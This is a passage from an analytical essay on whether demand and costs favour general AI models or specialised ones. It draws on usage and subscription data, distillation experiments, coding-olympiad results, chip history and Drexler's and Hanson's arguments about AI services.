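When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's previous flagship model, without advance notice (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit complaint with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

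The people who felt this strongly were probably a small minority. OpenAI (2026) reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying customers could choose it. If the 0.1% refers to all users, and about 5% of users paid, then roughly 2% of paying customers still chose it daily. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February, and Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of messages about it arrived during a live podcast recording with Altman.

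OpenAI says the complaints led it to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that the vast majority of use then moved to GPT-5.2. Many people who objected to GPT-5 may therefore have been happy with a stronger model if it was pleasant to talk to. GPT-4o was also a general model, so their loyalty to it is not evidence of demand for specialised models.

### What consumers and businesses want

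Altman came close to making the good-enough argument himself in December 2025. "The main thing consumers want right now is not more IQ," he said in an interview described in *I Spoke With Sam Altman* (Kantrowitz, 2025), though he added that businesses still did. Altman sees far more data on how people use ChatGPT than outsiders do. But Google had recently released a strong rival, Gemini 3, and a company losing its lead in model quality has an interest in saying that quality matters less to consumers.

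He said OpenAI would improve the model in different ways for different uses, but its goal was a model that everybody would like much better. He didn't conclude that it should build separate models for the two groups. If businesses pay for a more intelligent model, consumers may get it too, even if they didn't ask for it.

Business customers don't always want the strongest model either. Demirer studied demand on OpenRouter and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and found that most of it was for models well below the most intelligent available. For translation, for example, customers mostly used considerably weaker models. Demirer concludes that for many uses the extra intelligence doesn't appear to justify the higher price. The price of any given level of capability also falls quickly, so some buyers may be waiting for stronger models to get cheaper. Businesses' choices affect consumers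 because a company that makes a focused app chooses the model for its users.

App makers may also be slow to switch when a better model appears. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that older models on OpenRouter often keep their users, perhaps because testing a replacement takes work. But *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that four well-known models lost an average of about 15% to 25% of their share of revenue in the four weeks after a comparable rival came out. One of them, GPT-4o, faced 74 such releases, so many of these four-week periods must have overlapped, which makes it hard to know how much of the loss any one rival caused.

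### How much do people use ChatGPT?

In February 2026, Evans used OpenAI's figures to argue that ChatGPT's use was "a mile wide but an inch deep". In 2025, 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages, which is fewer than three a day, and about 5% paid. He thinks most people therefore don't notice the model differences that enthusiasts discuss.

Some of those users must have joined partway through the year, which lowers their totals. Regular use also seems to have become more common since then. In the June 2026 Pew survey, roughly half of US consumers who used AI said they used it daily.

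Still, Evans is right to treat light use as a sign that many people don't get much from AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) used online choice experiments to estimate how much money people would want for giving up generative AI. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of the amount.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the value of generative AI to US consumers was much greater than the revenue companies earned from it, so someone who pays nothing may still value ChatGPT a lot. Subscribers pay only for the difference between the free and paid versions. In the example above, if the free version has a capability of 60 and the paid version 80, the household that only writes emails has no reason to subscribe, even though it values the free version at $5 a month.

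### The "capability gap"

OpenAI agrees that most people use only a little of what its models can do. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that among Plus subscribers, a "power user" (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as much reasoning as the median user and almost three times as much per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the median Plus user.

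OpenAI attributes this gap to a lack of access and of what it calls "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to use AI for real work. It wants to close the gap with measures such as training and partnerships with schools. In the December interview, Altman similarly said that most people were still asking much the same questions they had asked GPT-4.

Evans thinks OpenAI uses the term "capability gap" to avoid admitting that it lacks a product that clearly meets people's needs. A better model won't necessarily help someone who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week. They may need more guidance than an empty text box provides, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

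OpenAI's measurements don't settle the dispute because they count reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces as it works through a problem. These counts show how much reasoning the model did, but not how much the user benefited. Someone who wants a pancake recipe, for example, needs very little reasoning and isn't missing anything. The heise article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises OpenAI for treating heavier use of reasoning as a sign of greater productivity, and points out that OpenAI would benefit most from the extra use.

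OpenAI's figures for business customers are just as ambiguous. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. Some probably didn't know how to use these features, while others may not have needed them for their jobs.

A better test would randomly give some light users lessons in what ChatGPT can do and others a focused product that runs on the same model. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the lessons should lead to a lasting increase in use, while if Evans's is right, the focused product should increase use more. A third group could get a stronger model and nothing else. If that group's use didn't change, the result would fit the good-enough argument, but also Evans's explanation, because people who don't know what to type into a blank box can't benefit from a better model.

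### What subscribers do when a better model appears

Switching between AI subscriptions rose around major model releases, which suggests that at least some paying consumers care about stronger models. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found this using US credit and debit card payments up to April 2026. About 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one major AI service, nearly all of them on plans that cost $30 a month or less.

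In the month when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of people who switched to it from a rival or resubscribed was about 25% higher than in a normal month, according to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). It was 23% higher the month after. So if 20 in every 1,000 people would normally have switched or resubscribed, about 25 did in the month of the release. Some consumers clearly respond to better models, but these figures don't suggest that most do.

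Anthropic seems to have gained the most from a new model. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the share of consumers who paid Anthropic tripled to 0.5% between January and April 2026, after the company released Claude 4.6. But many people deleted ChatGPT during the same period over OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, so the new model doesn't account for the whole increase.

*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes other limits of the card records. The records leave out free users and accounts that employers pay for, and they don't show why customers switched. A new model also brings news coverage and often new features, which could attract customers too. Two of the four researchers sit on an advisory council at Fiserv, the company that supplied the data, and one of them is also a paid consultant to Fiserv.

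New models may also attract people who weren't using AI before. A study of seven AI assistants, summarised in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Cybersecurity Budgeting*, used app-store data from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that the whole market tended to grow around major launches, with little sign that the leading assistants were taking users from one another.

Many subscribers to AI services leave within a year. OpenAI kept about 45% of its paying customers for a year, the most of the four providers studied, while Netflix and Spotify kept nearly 70%. Customers are also very sensitive to price. Egan and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about −4.6, so a provider that raised its price by 1% would lose about 4.6% of its paying customers.

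Competition could produce these results, which seem to support the good-enough argument, even if people valued capability highly. Suppose two equally good assistants are each worth $50 a month to a user and both cost $20. If one raises its price to $25, she will switch to the other, although she would have paid $50 if there had been no alternative. If one improves enough to be worth $10 more to her and the other soon catches up, neither can charge more. But if one stops improving while the other continues, she will switch to the better one. Consumers could therefore push developers to make better models without paying more for them.

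Egan and colleagues' other findings fit this explanation. Consumers care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all, and they increasingly see the main assistants as close substitutes. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, notes that fewer people pay for several services as the leading models become more capable. This may be because people need a second assistant less once the first can do more.

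### New uses and heavy users

People can't easily say how much they would value an ability they have never tried. A better image generator drew many new users to ChatGPT, and Alexa+ users began asking for far more recipes. Few of those people would have said their old chatbot or speaker lacked intelligence. Both examples involve a wider range of tasks as well as better performance, and range is part of general capability.

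A fairly small number of people with hard tasks can also add a lot to total demand for more capable models. Suppose ten households all want help with emails, but only one wants help with its accounts. Raising capability from 60 to 100 would be worth $40 a month to that household and nothing to the other nine, but it would still raise the total the ten are willing to pay from $50 to $90 a month.

The real market partly fits this pattern, because a small group of heavy spenders provides much of the revenue. The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) reports that Claude has a fraction of ChatGPT's paying users, but Claude's users spend far more per person, and the gap is widening. A developer that looked only at the typical user could easily miss the demand for stronger models.

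### Advertising and free access

Many people will use a better model if somebody else pays for it. OpenAI introduced advertising on its Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). 新浪网's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats, upgraded the free version's default model and added a "Think" button for deeper reasoning. Evans had argued in February that advertising was partly a way to pay for giving free users the latest models, in the hope that they would use ChatGPT more.

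*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) finds that people prefer an advertising-funded service as a compromise between a free one and a subscription, but that intrusive advertisements reduce their engagement.

But advertising can't currently pay for much extra capability. In August 2026, it was bringing in $1 billion a year, or about $1 for each user who didn't subscribe, compared with $240 from each Plus subscriber.

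Advertising income depends on how often people come back, so OpenAI benefits from giving free users a stronger model only if they then use ChatGPT more or start paying. The router seems to have had the opposite effect, at least when better answers took longer. Free users may therefore get new capabilities mainly after subscribers and businesses have paid for them, once the models are fast and cheap enough to give away.

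## Is it cheaper to build one general model or many specialised ones?

Even if consumers mostly choose general assistants, the models behind them could become specialised if specialised models did the work equally well for less money. On a podcast in 2020, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a short case for expecting specialisation. He pointed out that developers often find it easier to make two systems that each do one task well than one system that does both. For instance, a program that played a single Atari game well was easier to build than one that could play them all. He saw the same pattern in larger animals, which have more specialised cells, and in complex economies, which have more specialised workers.

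GPT-3 appeared that year, and in a written discussion of it Garfinkel listed some reasons why general systems might outcompete specialised ones after all. One was that a narrow task may not have enough data of its own to train a model. A developer with a trillion Shakespearean sonnets could train a sonnet-writing model on those alone, but Shakespeare wrote only 154, so the model has to learn English from other text first. Translation software for languages with few translated texts improves for a similar reason when developers also train it on other languages.

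His other two reasons concern how people use AI. Someone who doesn't know which tasks will come up may do better using one system that can attempt most of them than finding or building a narrow one each time. This is true of households, and in OpenAI's data, ChatGPT users try new kinds of task for months after they join. Coordinating several systems on one job also takes some time, as it does when three people cook a meal together.

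Garfinkel didn't think these reasons settled the question. Scarce data gives a company a reason to train a general model, but the company could still turn that model into a narrow one before releasing it. As in Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services, AI might also become so good at building and coordinating narrow systems on request that nobody would need a general system for unexpected tasks.

### When does a general model pay for itself?

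Suppose a general model costs 100 units to build and 1 unit to adapt to each task, while a narrow model costs 5 units per task. For *n* tasks, the general route costs 100 + *n* and the narrow route costs 5*n*. If *F* is the cost of the general model, *a* the cost of adapting it and *s* the cost of a narrow model, the general route is cheaper when

*n* > *F* / (*s* − *a*) = 100 / (5 − 1) = 25 tasks.

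At 50 tasks, the general route costs 150 units and the narrow route 250. But a large model usually costs more to run. If each query to the general model costs 0.001 units more, its advantage of 100 units disappears after 100,000 queries, or 2,000 per task. On a more realistic scale, with units of $1 million and an extra tenth of a cent per query, the two routes would cost the same after 2 billion queries per task. ChatGPT was handling more than 2 billion messages a day by June 2025, though these were spread across a great many tasks.

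General models therefore suit a large number of tasks that each come up rarely, while narrow models suit a few that come up constantly. A task can be rare for each user but constant for the company that serves them. If a million customers each photograph two meals a day, the company receives 2 million photographs a day and has a good reason to look for a cheaper model.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an outsider's entry for an essay prize, bets that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform a single general system if both had the same data, computing power and memory. In the earlier example, covering 1,000 tasks would cost 5,000 units with narrow models and 1,100 with a general one, so the bet looks poor if most of the cost is in building the models. It looks better if most of the cost is in running them, and the essay assumes that a general system would need thousands of times more computing.

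### Training a small model on a large model's answers

A company can combine the two routes by having a general model work through many examples of one task, then fine-tuning a small model to give similar answers. This is called distillation. The small model only has to learn how to do that task, not everything the large model can do.

Suppose distillation costs 2 units per task and the resulting model is as cheap to run as a narrow one built from scratch. The table gives the total cost of covering 50 tasks, leaving out the running costs that all three routes share.

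| Queries per task | General model used directly | General model plus 50 distilled models | 50 narrow models built from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 175 | 200 | 250 |
| 1,500 | 225 | 200 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 400 | 200 | 250 |

The general model is the cheapest option up to 1,000 queries per task, and distillation is the cheapest above that. With 50 tasks, building narrow models from scratch is never the cheapest option, even when usage is so heavy that the general model is much too expensive to run. It would be the cheapest only if there were 33 tasks or fewer.

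Most companies have far fewer than 33 tasks, but they can share the cost of a general model. If the developer recovers its 100 units equally from 50 customers with one task each, every customer pays 2 units for access and 2 for distillation. The total of 4 units is still less than the 5 units for a model built from scratch. A market full of small specialised models could therefore depend on a few large general ones.

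### BloombergGPT and the programming olympiad

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. About half the training text came from financial documents, many of them from Bloomberg's own archives. The model did better on financial tasks than general models of similar size, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Researchers from Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan later tested GPT-4 on multi-step questions about company reports. It got about 76% right, compared with the 43% Bloomberg had reported for its own model. GPT-4 cost far more to build, but a bank could use it by paying only for its own queries.

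OpenAI had a similar experience with o1-ioi, a specialised model it prepared in 2024 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how researchers started from o1, a general reasoning model, and gave it more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training software rewards the successful attempts.

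The researchers also designed a contest strategy by hand. They split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 solutions for each part. Software then ran the solutions on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups to choose 50 solutions to submit. The system scored 213 out of 600 points, about average for the human contestants. Choosing 50 solutions at random would have scored 156.

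OpenAI later tried the same problems with o3, its next general reasoning model. The researchers gave o3 no special strategy. They had it write about 1,000 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one, which was one of the steps engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi.

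Specialisation helped at first. On the competitive programming site Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673, and the full o1-ioi system, which was specialised for programming contests, reached 2214. The general model o3 later reached 2724, though it was newer and had much more training, some of it on code. A company that pays for a specialised model still has to compete with whatever general model comes next, and in this case the specialised system's lead lasted only months.

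### Small coding models in 2026

Distillation has since made small specialists much stronger. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) started with two of Nvidia's general models, Nano and Ultra. Nano uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion, so Nano needs roughly an eighteenth of the computation for each word it writes.

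The researchers collected 22,000 programming problems, excluding every problem used for testing, and had a third general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million worked solutions for Nano to learn from. The table gives average scores for one attempt at each problem in IOI 2025 and LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of competition problems.

| Model | IOI 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nano before specialisation | 21.7% | 17.6% |
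| Nano after specialisation | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| Ultra before specialisation | 45.5% | 72.6% |
| Ultra after specialisation | 50.7% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (the teacher) | 55.3% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (another general model) | 66.0% | 83.8% |

The specialised Nano beat the original, much larger Ultra on the olympiad problems. It also did slightly better than its teacher on LiveCodeBench Pro. A company that only needed a model for programming contests could save a lot of money by using a small specialised one.

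Nearly all of Nano's improvement came from the general model's worked solutions. Learning from them raised its olympiad score from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then added less than two points. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score only to 24.9%.

A stronger starting model also remained an advantage. Ultra trained on fewer than half as many worked solutions as Nano, and went through them once rather than three times, yet specialised Ultra beat specialised Nano on every test. The gap grew when the models could make up to 50 submissions per problem and learn from their scores. Ultra then reached 502 points out of 600 and Nano 468, both above the gold medal threshold of 438.3. Ficek and colleagues conclude that a little extra training for a strong model can be better than a lot for a weak one when running costs aren't the main concern.

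A version of Ultra prepared for IOI 2026 scored 535.4 points, more than the best human contestant's 498.27. It was a fine-tuned general model with 550 billion parameters, not a cheap narrow one. Ficek and colleagues report no 2026 score for an unspecialised model, so it is unclear how much specialising contributed to the win.

Smaller specialised models have done less well on hard problems. *RefineRL* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters trained to check and correct its own code. Its score on the 2024 olympiad rose from 90 to 117 points, compared with 148.5 for a general model with 235 billion parameters. Nearly 80% of the larger model's score at less than 2% of its size would be good value for many apps, but not for users who need the remaining problems solved.

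Specialisation probably works better in programming contests than it would in most consumer products. Software can check a contest solution within seconds, and there are decades of old problems to train on. Nobody has a comparable collection of reliably marked examples for a consumer task such as writing a letter to a landlord.

### Two papers in favour of specialisation

Some researchers think AI should specialise for deeper reasons than the price of a query. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should give up artificial general intelligence as its goal. One of the four co-authors is Yann LeCun, whose company AMI is developing world models, an approach the paper recommends.

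Goldfeder and colleagues use the "No Free Lunch" theorem in their mathematical argument. Under this theorem, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can do well on some problems only by being suited to them. They add that a system with limited energy has less available for each task as the number of tasks grows.

The theorem is true, but it covers every possible problem, including an enormous number that nobody cares about, such as finding a pattern in random digits. The tasks people bring to a chatbot have a lot in common. A recipe, a tax question and a letter all require English, and what a model learns from one can help with the others. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every possible problem, but households don't need such a system.

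When tasks have little in common, training a model on one may make it worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. Many developers reduce it with a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its internal parts. Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably see this as a form of specialisation, though a single company trains all the parts together and sells access to them as one model. Nano and Ultra are both mixtures of experts, and both were general models before Ficek and colleagues specialised them.

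AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a much better example in favour of specialised models. Its developers chose the data and design for that one problem, and it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one AI system could fold both proteins and laundry as well as two specialised systems could. They are probably right, but consumers' requests are usually far more alike than those two jobs. Biologists seem to want both kinds of AI. According to an October 2026 entry in the AI research group Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a collection of short findings, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge using specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

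Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods which use more computing power effectively tend to beat those that rely on human expertise, and they want AI to learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data before it specialises. They propose aiming for AI that can quickly learn any useful task, including tasks that humans can't do. They expect this to take a variety of models, but a single model that could do it would have a lot of general capability.

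*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) focuses more on security. Broad training data come from all over the web, so developers have trouble finding private information or text planted to corrupt the model. A model that accepts very long inputs also gives attackers more ways to make it break its rules.

They also point to normal engineering practice. Programmers build large systems from parts that each have one defined job, so they can test each part separately and give it only the access it needs. If the part that sorts a person's email can't send messages, an attacker who takes control of it can't use it to send them. Their best example is SHA-256, a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only that, experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and software everywhere relies on it.

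These are good reasons to build focused products, but they have less bearing on which models to use inside them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many things. By that definition, an app with one function can be a specialised system even if it runs on a huge language model, so Cal AI would count as specialised. Limits on what the app can do protect its users whichever model it contains. The worry about corrupted training data applies to the model itself, but a small model trained on a general model's answers may pick up the same faults.

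### Stein's paradox and comparative advantage

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also present a statistical argument against their own position. It is known as Stein's paradox, and it concerns what happens when somebody estimates three or more unrelated quantities at once. Suppose there is one measurement of each, with independent, normally distributed errors whose variance is 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed that the total squared error will be lower on average if every measurement *x* is replaced by

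*x* × (1 − (*k* − 2)/*S*),

where *k* is the number of quantities and *S* is the sum of the squared measurements. For measurements of 2, 1 and 2, *S* is 9, so each estimate shrinks to eight-ninths of its measurement. The measurements can improve one another's estimates even if one is a temperature and another is a price.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues see this as a possible reason why models learn well from all sorts of data, but they note that the result ignores the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. A third limit is that the guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of any one quantity may get worse. This matters more than the other two limits to a company that only transcribes medical appointments because, unlike a developer that serves every kind of customer, it does not care about the total.

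One economic argument for specialised models draws on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Even if one country makes everything more efficiently than another, both gain when each specialises in what it is relatively best at, because the more efficient country can't make everything at once. The same reasoning applies to AI when computing power is scarce. If a chip can earn $10 an hour running a large model for lawyers or $1 an hour running the same model to set timers, its owner earns more by leaving the timers to a small model, even if the large one sets them slightly better.

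### A market where specialists outlasted a generalist

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialists could survive competition with a generalist by making AI agents bid for work. At each step of a task, the agents whose instructions fit the situation bid, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its action earns. An agent can therefore make money by leaving the task in a state that another agent will pay to take over. All agents may also owe rent. Those that run out of money disappear, while the richest produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

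In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, agents answered financial questions using company filings. Each specialist could use only one of four tools, such as web search. The researchers then added a generalist that could use all four. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks but soon shrank to a single agent, while two groups of specialists kept growing, to roughly five to eight agents each. The researchers found that the specialists' instructions had become more precise, while the generalist had collected a lot of broad advice.

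However, every agent in this market ran on the same general model, whose parameters never changed. The agents differed only in their instructions, bids and tools, so the experiment can't show that specialised models are better or cheaper. It is closer to a contest between focused apps that all rent one model from the same supplier. The market also dealt only with financial questions, so the generalist had little chance to benefit from its range. It might have stayed in business if each customer had needed help with many subjects, such as tax, health and cooking.

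The specialists' results were also mixed. On the financial questions, groups of specialists averaged 52.5%, compared with 45% for a single agent with every tool. On a mathematics test, they averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% the same model scored working alone without the restrictions, though their best run reached 57%.

### What happened with computer chips

Computer chips provide a much longer record of competition between general and specialised technology. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth studied why most computer users stayed with universal processors for decades and why some later switched to specialised chips. A universal processor can run any program, but its designers must compromise between many kinds of calculation. A graphics chip runs at about a third of the clock speed but does roughly 100 times as many calculations at once, which makes it much faster for work that divides into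 many similar pieces.

Specialised chips are expensive to develop. In 2018, getting one made with the latest technology cost about $80 million, which the company had to recover from a fairly small number of chips. The company also had to compete with improving universal processors, because customers who chose those could replace them with faster ones every few years, while a specialised chip stayed at the same speed.

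Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised chips a company would have to make before the investment paid off. When universal processors were improving by 48% a year, a specialised chip twice as fast needed sales of about 1 million. When improvement slowed to 8% a year, as it did between 2008 and 2013, the same chip needed sales of only about 81,000. For a chip 100 times as fast, the number fell from 83,000 to 15,000.

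The specialised chips in this comparison became worth making because universal processors would take longer to catch up, not because the specialised chips had improved. At 48% a year, performance for a given price improves about 50-fold in ten years, but at 8% it only doubles. A slowdown can also cause further slowing. Customers replace their computers less often, which leaves chipmakers with less money for the next improvement, and more customers then have a reason to switch to specialised chips.

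Graphics chips were among the main beneficiaries, and AI developers now use them to train general models. Specialised hardware has therefore made general AI cheaper, which shows that the parts of a technology do not always specialise together.

### A price that falls 13-fold a year

General AI models are getting cheaper far faster than universal processors did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question with a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 a question.

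The full study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), bases its main estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year, and cites others ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold. The exact rate is uncertain, but even threefold is much faster than 48%.

If a specialised model starts out cheaper than a general one and then does not improve, its lead lasts ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years, where *k* is how many times cheaper it is at the start and *g* is the factor by which the general technology improves each year. The table shows this for the two chip rates and for Roodman and Bye's estimate for AI.

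| Specialist's initial cost advantage | General technology improves 8% a year | 48% a year | 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 years | 1.8 years | 3 months |
| 10 times | 30 years | 6 years | 11 months |
| 100 times | 60 years | 12 years | 22 months |

A company that spends a year building a model with a tenfold cost advantage could therefore find the advantage gone by the time it finishes. In the earlier example, if the extra cost of a general query fell 13-fold, the 50 narrow models would become cheaper at 26,000 queries per task instead of 2,000.

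The savings from a specialised model also shrink as the price per question falls. Suppose an app answers a million questions a year and a specialised model would cut the cost by 90%. At 30 cents a question, the company would save $270,000 a year, enough to pay for some engineers. At $0.0004 a question, it would save $360.

General models have also become small enough to run on personal computers. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most advanced models. Barnes doubted that a general system would run on a phone. A graphics card is much more powerful than a phone, but the short lag suggests that a device with limited computing power may be able to use a less advanced general model instead of a narrow one.

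Specialised models can still be worth building despite falling prices. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A specialised model's tenfold cost advantage would last about 18 months at the later rate, compared with six months at the earlier one. Specialisation should therefore pay best for tasks that general models have done well for years and that are performed very often, such as transcribing speech.

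Replacing a specialised chip could cost tens of millions of dollars, but a company can fine-tune a small AI model again whenever a better general model is available to train it. Small specialised models may therefore survive rapid progress in general AI better than specialised chips survived rapid progress in processors. Models that companies build from scratch, as Bloomberg did, don't have this advantage.

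Benchmark prices also leave out much of the cost of real work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that people often have to retry a request and then check the result, and expected the total cost to fall far more slowly. Reducing this extra work could be a stronger reason to specialise than cheaper queries. If a doctor's time costs $1 a minute and each AI-written note takes a minute to check, a model accurate enough to make one check in ten unnecessary would save 10 cents per note on average. That is 250 times the $0.0004 it cost to answer a science question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

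## Do specialised products reduce the demand for general models?

A focused app reduces the demand for general models if it works without one. An app that uses a general model could also slow the development of such models if its maker pays the model's developer so little that nobody can afford to build a better one. In 2019, it was reasonable to expect most AI products to work without general models. Many now depend on them, so how app makers and model developers divide the money matters a lot.

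### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI would grow as a wide range of services, such as translating, driving and designing spacecraft. Together these could cover any task, because one of the services would be developing new ones. Somebody with an unusual task would have a system built for it, so nobody would need a single general agent that plans and acts across every kind of task.

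Drexler starts from the premise that people value an AI system for what it does, how reliably it does it, and how much time and money it takes to obtain. He argues that commercial and military competition rewards good services but doesn't by itself require a machine with open-ended, human-like abilities. No single service needs every ability, and a system that drives a car, for example, doesn't have to prove theorems.

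Drexler's other reasons come from engineering. Developers can test a component such as a vision system separately, reuse it in new products, and have independent systems check one another's work. Optimising a system for a limited task removes whatever doesn't help with that task, so he thought optimised components would have no spare capacity for planning world domination. He expected services to develop gradually from existing methods of building software, but thought a self-improving general agent would need conceptual breakthroughs.

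These arguments have less force against a general model than against a general agent. Drexler accepted that a translation system could draw on very broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. His forecast therefore supports the claim that products will be focused, but not that the models inside them will be. He also thought so many people wanted to build general AI that somebody probably would unless others prevented it.

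### How many tasks belong in one system?

The economist Robin Hanson responded in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that the issue is one of "task lumpiness", or how many tasks it is efficient to bundle into one system. He compared it to the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to take over the economy, but most scholars now think that unregulated firms would not become so large. A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or if a useful contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, buying tends to be more efficient.

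Hanson quoted several critics of Drexler. Rohin Shah expected a single system trained end to end to eventually outperform a structured collection of services, as had already happened in computer vision and language. Peter McCluskey noted that dividing software into modules seemed less important in machine learning than in ordinary programming. Another critic argued that if many services needed similar abilities, combining them would be more efficient. Hanson replied that even the best machine learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope would need more. He thought people had often overestimated how easy it was to create huge firms or large unstructured programs.

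Hanson's critics were right about the models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and later general models could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. These services do need similar abilities, and developers have combined them in one model. But Hanson's reasoning about when firms should buy fits most app makers well, because many companies still sell the services separately and buy access to the shared model. An API makes this easy by letting the developer publish a price and charge for each use.

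The shared model also makes some focused products possible. Suppose building a model for one task costs 10, so nobody builds one for a task worth 5. If a general model already exists and costs 1 to adapt, a company can serve that task at a profit as long as it pays less than 4 for access. But a company serving only that task could not fund the general model by itself. Only a few firms can afford to build a leading model, and they need to recover the cost from many customers.

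### Will buyers want systems that plan?

Some valuable jobs, such as running an experiment, launching a product or organising a family holiday, require people to predict the results of different actions and choose which to take. A collection of separate answers is not enough for this, so buyers have a strong reason to want AI that can plan.

Developers may also produce such systems because of how they train AI. When there is too little data for a specific task, the cheapest approach may be to train a broad system that can plan and then adapt it to that task. A model might even learn to plan without anyone intending it, if planning helps it do well at something else, such as predicting text.

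Demand for planning is not always demand for one general planner, because several specialised systems can produce a plan together. For a family holiday, one could suggest routes, another could predict delays, and a third could check the total cost against the budget. Other tasks, such as translation and classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning at all. People have also often been wrong about which abilities a task requires. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without being able to do anything else, though some had thought a machine would need something close to general intelligence to do it.

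Garfinkel's point about unexpected tasks applies especially to planners. If an airline cancels the family's flight, the holiday planner may need to read an insurance policy and write a complaint. A general model can already do both.

### Hearing aids and transistors

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg theorised that improving a general-purpose technology makes it more worthwhile to invent new applications for it. In their theory, better applications, such as focused products, then increase demand for the technology, which raises the return on improving it further.

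People who want a narrow product can help to pay for a general technology, as buyers of hearing aids did with transistors. Hearing aid makers were among the first companies to put transistors in consumer products, in the early 1950s, because transistors were small and used little power. Their customers only wanted to hear better, but their money supported an industry that later made computer chips. The US military was a much more important early customer, so hearing aids provided only a small part of that support.

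The theory also explains why firms may invest too little. A chipmaker pays the full cost of a better chip but shares the benefit with its customers. A company that invents a popular use for chips increases the chipmaker's sales, which may lead to better chips for other companies, but those companies don't pay the inventor. Because each firm considers only its own profit, together they invest less than would be best for the group.

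Better applications increase the total value of improving a general model, but the model's developer may receive too little of that value to justify the work.

### Bargaining over a general model

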